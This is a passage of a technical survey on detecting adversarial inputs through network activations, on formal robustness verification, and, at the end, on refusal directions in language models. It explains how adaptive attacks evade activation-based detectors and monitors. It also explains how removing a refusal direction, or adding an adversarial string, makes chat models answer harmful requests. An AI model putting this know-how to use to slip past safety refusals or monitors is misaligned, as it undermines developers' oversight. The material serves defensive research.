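where $h$ is the list of activations for the input, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix that all classes share. The inverse of $\Sigma$ gives more weight to departures that are rare on clean images. For example, suppose two channels each have a variance of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1 above average, the score is only 1.05. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, it is 20.

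Lee and colleagues compute this distance at several layers and use a sample of clean and attacked images to learn how much weight to give each layer. On a 34-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.999 against FGSM and 0.958 against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their introduction presents 95.8% as a detection rate at 5% false alarms, but their results list the figure as an AUROC, and an AUROC of 0.958 is much easier to achieve than that detection rate.

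When the layer weights were learned from FGSM images only, the AUROC for the Carlini–Wagner attack fell slightly, to 0.939. For DeepFool, which also looks for small changes to the image, it fell from 0.916 to 0.781. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

### Distances to the nearest neighbours

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use the distances between an input's activations and those of nearby clean images. In $m$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^m$. When $m$ is large, most of the nearest neighbours are therefore almost equally far away. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

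$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

If an input's four nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 1.7. Distances of 3.2, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 10.5. Ma and colleagues expect attacked images to have higher values than ordinary ones. Ordinary images vary in relatively few ways, but an attack can change every pixel independently and so push an image off the surface on which ordinary images lie.

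The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) method compares each input with 100 clean images, computes one LID estimate per layer, and trains a simple classifier on the estimates. As a control, the training set includes images with random noise of the same size as the attack, labelled as harmless. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.989 against the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.824 against a one-step gradient attack. The results seem to depend on the network, since Lee and colleagues measured only 0.822 for LID against the Carlini–Wagner attack on their ResNet.

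### Stored activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only which neurons are on. After training, they run the training images through the network again. For each class $c$, they store the set $Z_c$ of patterns that correctly classified images produce in a layer near the output. When the network assigns a new input to class $c$, the monitor computes

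$$s(x) = \min_{p \in Z_c} H\big(\mathrm{pat}(x),\, p\big),$$

where $\mathrm{pat}(x)$ is the input's pattern and $H$ is the Hamming distance, the number of neurons whose states differ. The monitor raises a warning if the score exceeds a limit $\gamma$. If a layer has three neurons, the only stored pattern is 001 and $\gamma$ is 1, the monitor accepts 001, 101, 011 and 000 and warns about the other four patterns.

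Binary decision diagrams store these sets compactly, and lookup time grows only linearly with the number of neurons. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in larger layers Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most influence the class.

The table shows the results for 40 neurons in an MNIST network that misclassifies 1.19% of images. The last column follows from the others.

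| $\gamma$ | Images with a warning | Warnings that are errors | Errors with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

A larger $\gamma$ makes each warning more reliable, but at $\gamma = 2$ the monitor misses five errors out of six.

Cheng and colleagues designed the monitor for unfamiliar inputs, such as a scooter that a network labels as a car, and did not test it on attacks. To evade it, an attack must produce an activation pattern close to one stored for the wrong class. That may be easy, since Li and colleagues found that in layers near the output, attacked images cluster by the class the network wrongly predicts. The monitor also can't detect changes in activation that leave every neuron in the same state.

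Later monitors store a range of values for each neuron. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes this approach alongside on/off patterns. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits per neuron and widens the stored sets to allow for any disturbance up to a fixed size. This avoids false alarms from harmless disturbances, but an attack is also a small disturbance. If the monitor allows for disturbances to the pixels, it has to accept attacks up to that size on its training images, unless it keeps a separate set for each class.

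### Comparing a network with an altered copy

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presents AmI, a detector that checks whether a face-recognition network bases its answer on recognisable parts of the face. It first looks for "witness" neurons for the eyes, nose and mouth. To find the nose witnesses, Tao and colleagues replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and select the neurons whose activations change more than the median for their layer. They then paste the original nose onto other faces and select the neurons whose activations change no more than the median. A neuron is a witness if it passes both tests. Each facial part has fewer than 20 witnesses in any layer.

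AmI then runs a copy of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens any other neuron whose activation exceeds the witnesses' average. It changes an activation $v$ to

$$v' = \begin{cases} \epsilon v + \big(1 - e^{-(v - \min)/(\beta\sigma)}\big)\, v & \text{for a witness,} \\[4pt] e^{-(v-\mu)/(\alpha\sigma)}\, v & \text{for a weakened neuron,} \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in that layer, and $\min$ is the smallest of them. The default settings are $\epsilon = 1.15$, $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 60$. A witness one standard deviation above the minimum is then multiplied by 1.17. With $\beta = 5$, it would be multiplied by 1.33.

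AmI raises an alarm if the copy and the original network identify a face as different people. The method is based on the assumption that attacks work through neurons with no clear link to facial features, so weakening those neurons should change the answer. Tao and colleagues report that AmI detected 94% of attacked images across seven kinds of attack, with 9.91% false alarms. If one input in 1,000 were attacked, fewer than 1% of alarms at these rates would be correct.

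The tests in the AmI paper did not include an attacker who tries again after a failure. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, attacked the original network without taking AmI into account, discarded any image that AmI flagged, and tried again. This eventually succeeded for every photograph, with changes about a third of the usual size, so the final detection rate was 0%.

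The median number of attempts was 25. If every attempt had the same chance of success, AmI would have stopped about 97% of them. Tao and colleagues' figures may therefore be roughly right for single attempts, but AmI still does not protect against someone who can test images on their own copy first.

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, could not reproduce even the single-attempt figures with the default settings. AmI detected 19% and 40% of the images from two versions of an attack that adds a visible patch, compared with the published 97% and 98%. Ma and Ye matched the published results only by choosing a different $\beta$ for different attacks (8 for patches, 12 for FGSM and up to 19 for printed glasses), which a defender can't do without knowing the attack in advance.

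With $\beta = 5$, AmI caught all three images that Ma and Ye had used to confirm Carlini's result. However, it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that had failed to fool the network (92%), compared with only 10 of 4,251 such images at the default setting. AmI's results also varied with the software. It missed an attacked photograph on Linux with one machine-learning library but caught the corresponding one on Windows and Mac with another.

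### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker with full access can search for an image that both fools the classifier and gets a low score from the detector. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors this way and evaded them all. The table shows results for four that use internal activations or random changes to them. The last column shows how much larger the average $\ell_2$ change had to be than for an undefended network.

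| What the detector uses | Detection when the attacker ignores it | When the attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner layers, read by a second network (CIFAR-10) | 99% for weak attacks; 81% for a strong one, with 28% false alarms | Evaded, 34% larger change |
| Principal components of the first inner layer (CIFAR-10) | 56%, with 40% false alarms | No separate test |
| Density of clean images near the input in the last hidden layer (MNIST) | Effective | Evaded, 86% larger change |
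| Disagreement between runs with random units off (MNIST) | 75% | Evaded 98% of the time, 80% larger change |
| Disagreement between runs with random units off (CIFAR-10) | 95% | Evaded, about five times larger change |

The density detector failed on CIFAR-10 even when the attack did not try to evade it. For 80% of the images, the attacked version looked more typical of its class than the original did. Randomly switching units off gave the best protection, because an attack then has to work for many versions of the network at once, but the attack's changes to CIFAR-10 images were still invisible.

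An adaptive attack can also fail because the attacker designed it badly. The detector that turns off random units still detected 60% of the attacked images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt. After they changed the quantity that the attack minimises, 98% of the attacks succeeded.

The strongest result for LID comes from a test in which Ma and colleagues tried to evade their own detector and failed on 95.7% to 100% of images. This result is open to doubt because their attack lowered the LID estimate at only one layer, even when the detector used all of them. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) also found that LID was ineffective against images made to fool a different network, an attack that requires no knowledge of the detector.

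### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a way to judge detection claims without designing a new attack. Consider a classifier that can also reject an input. It is a robust detector for an image at budget $\varepsilon$ if it classifies the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\varepsilon$. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ and never rejects anything:

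1. Run the detector on the image. If the detector accepts it, return the detector's answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search every image within $\varepsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and return the answer for that image.

Suppose the detector is robust at 8/255 and an attacker has changed an image by at most 4/255. The detector accepts the clean original, which is within 4/255 of the attacked image, so there is always an accepted image for the search to find. Any image the search considers is within 4/255 of the attacked one, and therefore within 8/255 of the original. If the detector accepts an image that close to the original, its answer is right. For the same reason, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

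The search is far too slow to be a practical defence for real networks, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a classifier with 90% at 4/255. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.

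To check published detectors, Tramèr uses a cautious lower limit:

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\ge\; 1 - (\text{false alarms} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{clean errors}).$$

Of 14 detectors, 12 reported results that implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector scored at least 81% at 20/255, while the best classifier at 10/255 reached 59%. For LID on MNIST, the figures were 99% and 72%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as if they covered the worst case. That standard is harsh on Ma and colleagues, who described LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples, but it is appropriate for anyone who would rely on these detectors for security.

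Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ gives a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$, which rejects an image if any other image within $\varepsilon/2$ gets a different answer. Being able to reject images therefore roughly doubles the perturbation size that a defence can withstand. Defences with mathematical guarantees closely match this prediction. The classifier that Tramèr examined had 39% guaranteed accuracy at 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. The theorem requires a true distance metric between images, so it does not cover patches.

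### A detector trained against its own attackers

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) protect a normally trained ResNet-18 classifier with a second network, the verifier. For each class, they first find up to 256 activations that best separate genuine images from attacked images that the classifier assigns to that class. They then generate attacked training images that fool the classifier, mislead the verifier and imitate the activations of genuine images. The verifier learns to give these attacked images their original labels. In use, an image's alarm score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the class the classifier chose.

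The table shows the detection rates when attackers targeted both networks, with budgets of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 3.0 in $\ell_2$.

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$, 1% false alarms | $\ell_\infty$, 5% false alarms | $\ell_2$, 1% false alarms | $\ell_2$, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | 24.8% | 41.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 29.0% | 46.9% | 47.2% | 62.0% |

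The collapse under $\ell_2$ attacks is not surprising, because the verifier was trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and the $\ell_2$ budget is six times the usual one for CIFAR-10. With the thresholds used in practice, the verifier missed 57% of otherwise successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10. It still did much better than a Mahalanobis detector and a detector trained on activations did when attackers targeted those directly.

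These results also pass Tramèr's check. With 5.6% false alarms, 57.2% missed attacks and 7.0% clean errors, robust accuracy at 8/255 is at least about 30%, which does not imply an extraordinarily robust classifier at 4/255.

The activations contributed little to this result. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a verifier without them and found that most of the benefit came from training against attacks on the verifier itself. The chosen activations mainly improved accuracy on clean images. In effect, the verifier is a second, adversarially trained classifier. Its accuracy on clean images is 85.7%, compared with 93.0% for the classifier it protects.

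A detector that reads one network's activations stops working when the developer replaces that network. *GraphRectify* (2026), by the same researchers, addresses this by keeping the part of the detector that compares layers and retraining only the part that translates the new network's activations. This gave a higher overall AUROC than training a new detector when both the classifier and the detector were attacked, though a new detector remained competitive when data were very scarce.

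Sperl (2023), in *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis*, also trained a second network to flag attacked inputs, using either activations or gradients. For the gradient version, Sperl counted the steps an adaptive attack needs to succeed in at least 80% of attempts. This measures how much work the detector adds for an attacker, which can matter even if the attack still succeeds.

### Attackers who do not know the detector

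Simple detectors work fairly well against attacks that aren't designed to evade them. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares six standard detectors, fitted only to clean images, on an AlexNet for CIFAR-10 under 16 attacks. With the best detector for each attack, the penultimate layer's activations gave an average AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.798 for a more elaborate description of the network's computation. Such detectors could flag standard attacks for review, although choosing the best one for each attack makes the 0.918 average somewhat optimistic.

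An attacker can evade a detector without knowing its weights. Carlini and Wagner gave an attacker half of the training data to build a copy of a detector that reads inner layers. Images that evaded the copy also evaded the real detector 84% of the time, or 98% when the images were changed somewhat more. The defender therefore also has to hide what kind of detector is in use.

Detectors are more reliable on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has designed to fool them. Lee and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on house-number photographs from SVHN, which belong to none of its classes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 96.4% of them, compared with 32.5% for a detector based on the network's confidence alone. They had tuned the Mahalanobis detector on sample SVHN images. When they tuned it on FGSM images instead, it still flagged 75.8%.

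## Proving robustness from activation patterns

A robustness proof covers every input within the perturbation budget, whereas testing an attack or a detector covers only the inputs tried. In a ReLU network, the activation pattern is a natural starting point for such a proof because the network is a single affine function on each linear region, where the pattern is constant, and there is a simple formula for the nearest input that an affine classifier gets wrong.

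### A certificate from one region

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) compares two distances from an input: $d_B$, the distance to the edge of its linear region, and $d_D$, the distance at which the region's affine formula would change the answer. The formula is valid up to $d_B$, so no perturbation smaller than both distances can change the answer. If $d_D$ is smaller than $d_B$, the formula still holds where the answer changes, so $d_D$ is exactly the size of the smallest perturbation that changes it.

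In the earlier two-neuron network, the input (0.6, 0.3) has $d_B = 0.05$, the distance at which $h_2$ switches on, and $d_D = 0.15$. The certificate is therefore 0.05, although the nearest error is 0.0875 away.

Checking the region on the other side of the nearest boundary can close this gap. With $h_2$ on, the formula reaches zero at 0.0875. The next boundary, where $h_1$ switches off, is farther away, at 0.15, so this distance is exact. Real networks have far more boundaries, and Croce and colleagues stop after checking five neighbouring regions.

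### Training for larger regions

The regions of normally trained networks are too small to give useful certificates. Croce and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big),$$

where $d_D$ counts as negative if the network misclassifies $x$, and $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ are the distances to aim for. With both set to 0.1, the two-neuron network has a penalty of 0.5 at (0.6, 0.3), all of it from the nearby boundary of $h_2$. In practice the penalty averages over many nearby boundaries, so that each update moves more than one of them.

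The penalty worked best on a traffic-sign classifier with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. Croce and colleagues found the exact smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images, compared with about 1% for a normally trained network. The share was 11% on Fashion-MNIST and 0.2% on MNIST, and it was close to zero for convolutional networks on all three datasets.

Exact distances also make it possible to check whether an attack finds the smallest adversarial perturbation. On the traffic signs, the Carlini–Wagner attack returned a perturbation at least 10% larger than necessary for 18.5% of the test images. Even a strong attack can therefore make a network look more robust than it is.

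For larger networks, Croce and colleagues had to use other methods of proof. One is a bound by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, who also train networks directly on it, and the other is an exact solver limited to two minutes per image. The table gives the range that must contain the true robust accuracy of a small convolutional network. The lower figure is the share of images proved robust, and the upper figure is the share left after excluding images for which attacks or the solver found errors.

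| Training | MNIST, budget 0.1 | CIFAR-10, budget 2/255 | CIFAR-10, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0–26% | 0–9% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial | 0–97% | 11.5–47.5% | 73.0% |
| Wong and Kolter | 95.6% | 52.0–53.4% | 61.1% |
| Region penalty | 94.0% | 39.0–42.5% | 65.4% |
| Region penalty and adversarial | 96.4% | 45.8–52.1% | 64.6% |

An MNIST network given only adversarial training is probably robust, but the methods cannot prove any of that robustness. Adding the penalty removes nearly all of that uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the penalty quadruples the share of inputs proved robust but lowers clean accuracy by more than eight points.

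Some of this gain comes from networks becoming easier to prove robust rather than harder to attack. Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the $d_D$ half of the penalty. For a one-layer Fashion-MNIST network, adding the $d_B$ half, which enlarges the regions, raised the average proved distance from 0.31 to 0.50 but lowered the average perturbation that the attack needed from 1.30 to 0.85. On traffic signs, both figures rose.

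### Why unstable neurons make proofs slow

An exact verifier can also work on a whole ball around the input instead of one region at a time. It starts by bounding each neuron's total over the ball, as Zhu and colleagues' method for counting regions does. If the bounds show that a neuron can't switch between active and inactive, the neuron is stable, and the verifier can replace its ReLU with a fixed linear rule. The other neurons count as unstable.

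Take the two-neuron network with a budget of 0.085, just below the true distance. The total of $h_1$ lies between 0.13 and 0.47, so $h_1$ is stable. The total of $h_2$ lies between −0.27 and 0.07, so $h_2$ is unstable. There are three ways to find the lowest possible value of the score, $h_1 - 4h_2$, which has to stay positive:

| Method | Lower limit on the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bound each neuron separately | −0.15 | No proof |
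| Replace the ReLU of $h_2$ with a straight line above it | −0.01 | No proof |
| Treat "on" and "off" as separate cases | 0.02 | Proof |

The first method combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, although no single input produces both. The second keeps track of how both neurons depend on the input, but the line overestimates $h_2$. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes these methods as interval bound propagation and CROWN. Both are fast and never prove anything false, but they can fail to prove that a robust input is robust. Splitting into cases, known as branch and bound, always gives an answer given enough time.

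Verification can take a very long time because $U$ unstable neurons give up to $2^U$ cases. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that this growth makes each stabilised neuron valuable. Having twenty fewer unstable neurons reduces the maximum number of cases by a factor of about a million.

Verifiers use activation patterns to organise this search. NeuralSAT, the tool in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), explores a tree in which each path fixes some neurons as on or off. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses patterns to decide which images to verify together. If two images put a neuron in different states, that neuron is unstable in any set containing both, so the method groups images whose patterns differ in few places.

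### Training for stable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, train the network so that fewer neurons need splitting. For a neuron whose total lies between $l$ and $u$, they add the loss

$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u).$$

Bounds of 2 and 3 give a loss of about −1, while bounds of −2 and 3 give about +1. Training therefore pushes both bounds to the same side of zero.

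They first made the weights sparser, which gives the solver fewer variables. Before this, the solver proved robustness for only 19% of images on an adversarially trained MNIST network at a budget of 0.1, even with an hour for each image. With sparser weights, it proved robustness for 89% in two minutes each. Adding the stability loss made verification another 4 to 13 times faster across three budgets and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. In one comparison, giving this loss more weight cut the number of unstable neurons by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered clean accuracy by a full point.

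On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the effect on robustness itself is much less clear:

| Network | Clean | Under PGD | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without stability loss | 50.7% | 31.3% | 7.1% |
| With stability loss | 40.5% | 26.8% | 20.3% |

The proved share rose from 7.1% for the first network to 20.3% for the second, mainly because the solver finished more often within its two-minute limit. But accuracy under PGD fell from 31.3% to 26.8%, and clean accuracy fell by ten points. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its proved share and its accuracy under PGD, so the first network may well be the more robust of the two.

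The region penalty has much the same effect on the solver, because moving a region's edge away from an input keeps neurons from switching near that input. For 1,000 MNIST images, the solver took almost 2,000 minutes on a normally trained network and settled about 1% of them. With the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%. On the same MNIST architecture at a budget of 0.1, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave 96.4% proved accuracy, compared with 94.3% for Xiao and colleagues.

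### A class's shared pattern as the thing to verify

Each of these proofs covers a small ball around one image. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, object that such balls contain almost none of the inputs a network will receive in use. Any two MNIST images of the same digit are much further apart than 0.05, the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget in the 2021 verification competition. They propose instead to verify a neural activation pattern, a set of neuron states that most images of a class share.

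The pattern for a class comes from running its training images through the network and counting how often each neuron is on. With a tolerance $\delta$ of 0.99, the pattern requires a neuron to be on if it is on for at least 99% of the images, and off if it is off for at least 99%. All other neurons are free. Lowering $\delta$ fixes more neurons, so fewer inputs follow the pattern.

A verifier can then try to prove three properties:

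- no input follows the patterns of two different classes;
- the network assigns every input that follows a class's pattern to that class;
- the same holds for inputs that also lie within a given ball, which is easier to prove.

The verifier needs little modification because a pattern fixes some ReLUs in advance, which removes cases from the search. At $\delta = 1$, for any two MNIST patterns, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both. At $\delta = 0.99$, they proved that no input follows more than one. They also proved the second property for the digit 1 without restricting inputs to a ball, so the result covers every possible image that follows that digit's pattern.

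That pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, or 84%. For the other digits, the share ranges from 71% to 82%. These shares are below 99% because different images are exceptions for different neurons, and an image that is an exception for even one neuron doesn't follow the pattern. At $\delta = 0.9$, only 3% to 14% of each digit's test images follow the pattern.

By comparison, balls around the training images contain none of the test images, even at a radius of 0.2. This comparison somewhat understates the usefulness of balls, because a verifier can also draw one around a new image when it arrives. That would show that the network's answer is stable near the image, but not that the answer is correct.

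Geng and colleagues also tested seven MNIST images with known adversarial examples. Considering only inputs that follow the right class's pattern at $\delta = 0.99$, they proved six of the seven robust at a budget of 0.3. On a CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 ReLUs, they proved three of seven such images robust at 0.12, ten times the usual budget. This required a tolerance of 0.9, and they checked only one wrong class per image.

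### Removing neurons that the proof does not need

Many of the fixed neurons are unnecessary for the proof. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, look for a pattern in which freeing any one more neuron would make the proof fail. Their basic method frees one neuron at a time, calls the verifier, and fixes the neuron again if the proof fails. A faster version frees random groups of neurons. A third method uses adversarial examples to guess which neurons matter, and keeps a neuron fixed if its state in some attacked image contradicts the pattern.

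The table shows the results for the digit 0 in an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons.

| Method | Neurons fixed | Verifier calls | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

The digits 1 and 4 gave similar results. Almost every test image of these digits therefore follows a pattern that provably determines the network's answer. Random groups achieve most of this with under 5% of the calls. The one-at-a-time search's result depends on the order in which it tries the neurons, so a smaller pattern may exist.

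Geng and colleagues also estimate that the minimal patterns cover regions up to a billion times larger in volume. An increase this large can come from a small increase in width, because an MNIST image has 784 dimensions and widening a box by 2.7% in each is enough to multiply its volume by a billion.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar search to circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour. The search removes components as long as a verifier can confirm that the circuit still matches the network.

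### Inputs outside the pattern

A proof about a pattern gives no guarantee for inputs that don't follow it. At $\delta = 0.99$, these inputs include about 22% of the ordinary MNIST test images and the known adversarial examples for the six images above. Those adversarial examples still fool the network, and the proof shows only that they don't follow the correct class's pattern.

A user could reject every input that doesn't follow the pattern for its predicted class, as runtime monitors do. But if an attack turns a 7 into an image that follows the pattern for 1, this check accepts the image, and the proof is still correct because the network does answer "1". The proof links the network's activations to its output without involving the true label, unlike a proof for a ball around a correctly labelled image. In Geng and colleagues' 2022 test, 24 images already followed the pattern of a digit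 other than their label, though some of the labels may be wrong.

In the later paper, Geng and colleagues tested patterns against attacks on VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. For each test image, they made 100 adversarial examples with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the patterns rejected all of them. However, they seem to have used the pattern of the image's original class, which a defender would not know, and neither attack was designed to imitate a pattern.

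Making refusal safe would require a proof that no input within the budget of a correctly labelled image follows another class's pattern. The same verifiers could attempt this proof, but neither paper reports one. Minimal patterns probably make it harder, because their larger regions contain more inputs an attacker could use. Tramèr's argument about detectors also implies that such a proof at a budget of 0.3 should be about as surprising as a classifier that is robust at 0.15.

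### How large a network can be

Geng and colleagues could not verify any pattern for VGG-19, even though they used only the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers. Proofs about balls reach larger networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the networks that the competing tools attempted:

| Network | Weights |
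|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 |

The size of VGG-16 is misleading because some of its tasks let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformers had two or three layers and classified only about 60% of clean images correctly, and the attacker's budget was 1/255. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 2,575 tasks in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, but many of these tasks involved small networks for jobs such as aircraft control.

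Verifiers can have bugs. One set of tasks in the competition contains only networks with a deliberately hidden counterexample, so a tool that reports a proof for one of them is almost certainly wrong. Rounding also causes problems. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

Memory, like time, limits the size of these proofs. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights across two graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each and completed a proof for a CIFAR-100 network almost identical to a standard ResNet-18. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes that the verifier keeps for each neuron took up most of the memory, so splitting the weights saves only a limited amount.

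The competition's language tasks are even smaller. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The tools verify the classifier that takes this list as input and has 128 hidden neurons, but not the language model itself.

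## Applying the analysis to language models

Verifiers cannot yet handle a full language model, so defences for these models rely on comparing activations, training on them or monitoring them. Much of the method carries over from image classifiers, but the inputs and attacks differ, and researchers mostly study directions in activation space instead of single neurons.

### From pixels to prompts

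A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to every token's list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Every token has its own activations at every layer, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. A researcher therefore has to choose a position in the text to analyse, as well as a layer.

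An attack on a language model is usually a prompt that elicits a response the developer trained the model to refuse. The perturbation budget has no natural equivalent, because the attacker can write any text. Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a small amount the way they can raise a pixel value by 8/255. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that gradient attacks therefore can't be applied directly to text.

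For language models, two error rates replace robust and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that produce a harmful response, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Another language model usually judges whether a response is harmful, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

### Finding a direction

Directions in the residual stream tend to match concepts better than single neurons do. The simplest way to find one is to run the model on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract the average activations:

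$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^{\text{harmful}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^{\text{harmless}}),$$

where $h(x)$ is the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Suppose it has only two numbers, which average (3, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 5) for harmless ones. Then $r = (2, 0)$. A new prompt with activations (2.5, 9) scores 2.5 along this direction, much closer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1. The second number has no effect because it doesn't differ between the two sets.

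The subtraction captures every difference between the sets, not just harmfulness. If the harmful prompts are all blunt commands and the harmless ones polite questions, $r$ partly measures politeness. *Harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that a direction that captures only such surface cues can still score well on prompts like those used to find it.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 128 prompts of each kind. They computed a candidate direction for each combination of layer and fixed template token after the user's instruction. They then picked the candidate that most strongly affected refusal on a separate set of prompts.

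When Arditi and colleagues removed this direction from the activations, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. One model, asked about the health benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous. These results are causal evidence that the direction controls refusal, but they don't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could equally stand for "harm" or "danger".

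Refusal also has more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found them to be distinct. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Analysis with a sparse autoencoder suggests this is because the different kinds share a core of features, and each adds a few that shape its style.

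### What adversarial prompts change

Arditi and colleagues also ran 128 harmful requests through the smallest of their models in three versions: unchanged, with an adversarial string added at the end, and with a random string of the same length added instead. The random string serves the same purpose as the noise control for images. The activations at the last token aligned strongly with the refusal direction for the unchanged requests and for those with random strings. With the adversarial string, the alignment dropped to about the level of harmless requests.

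They traced part of this drop to the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally took most of their information from the harmful request, but the adversarial string shifted their attention to itself. This analysis covers one string and one small model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) later reported the same drop in alignment for other adversarial prompts.

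The drop has two possible explanations. Either the prompt hides the harm from the model, or the model still represents the request as harmful but fails to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by comparing activations at the last token of the instruction and the last template token before the reply. Harmful requests that the model had wrongly answered lay closer to other harmful requests at the first position, but closer to other answered requests at the second.

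To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. Zhao and colleagues accept, in the discussion below their forum summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that the refusal direction may simply produce refusal words.

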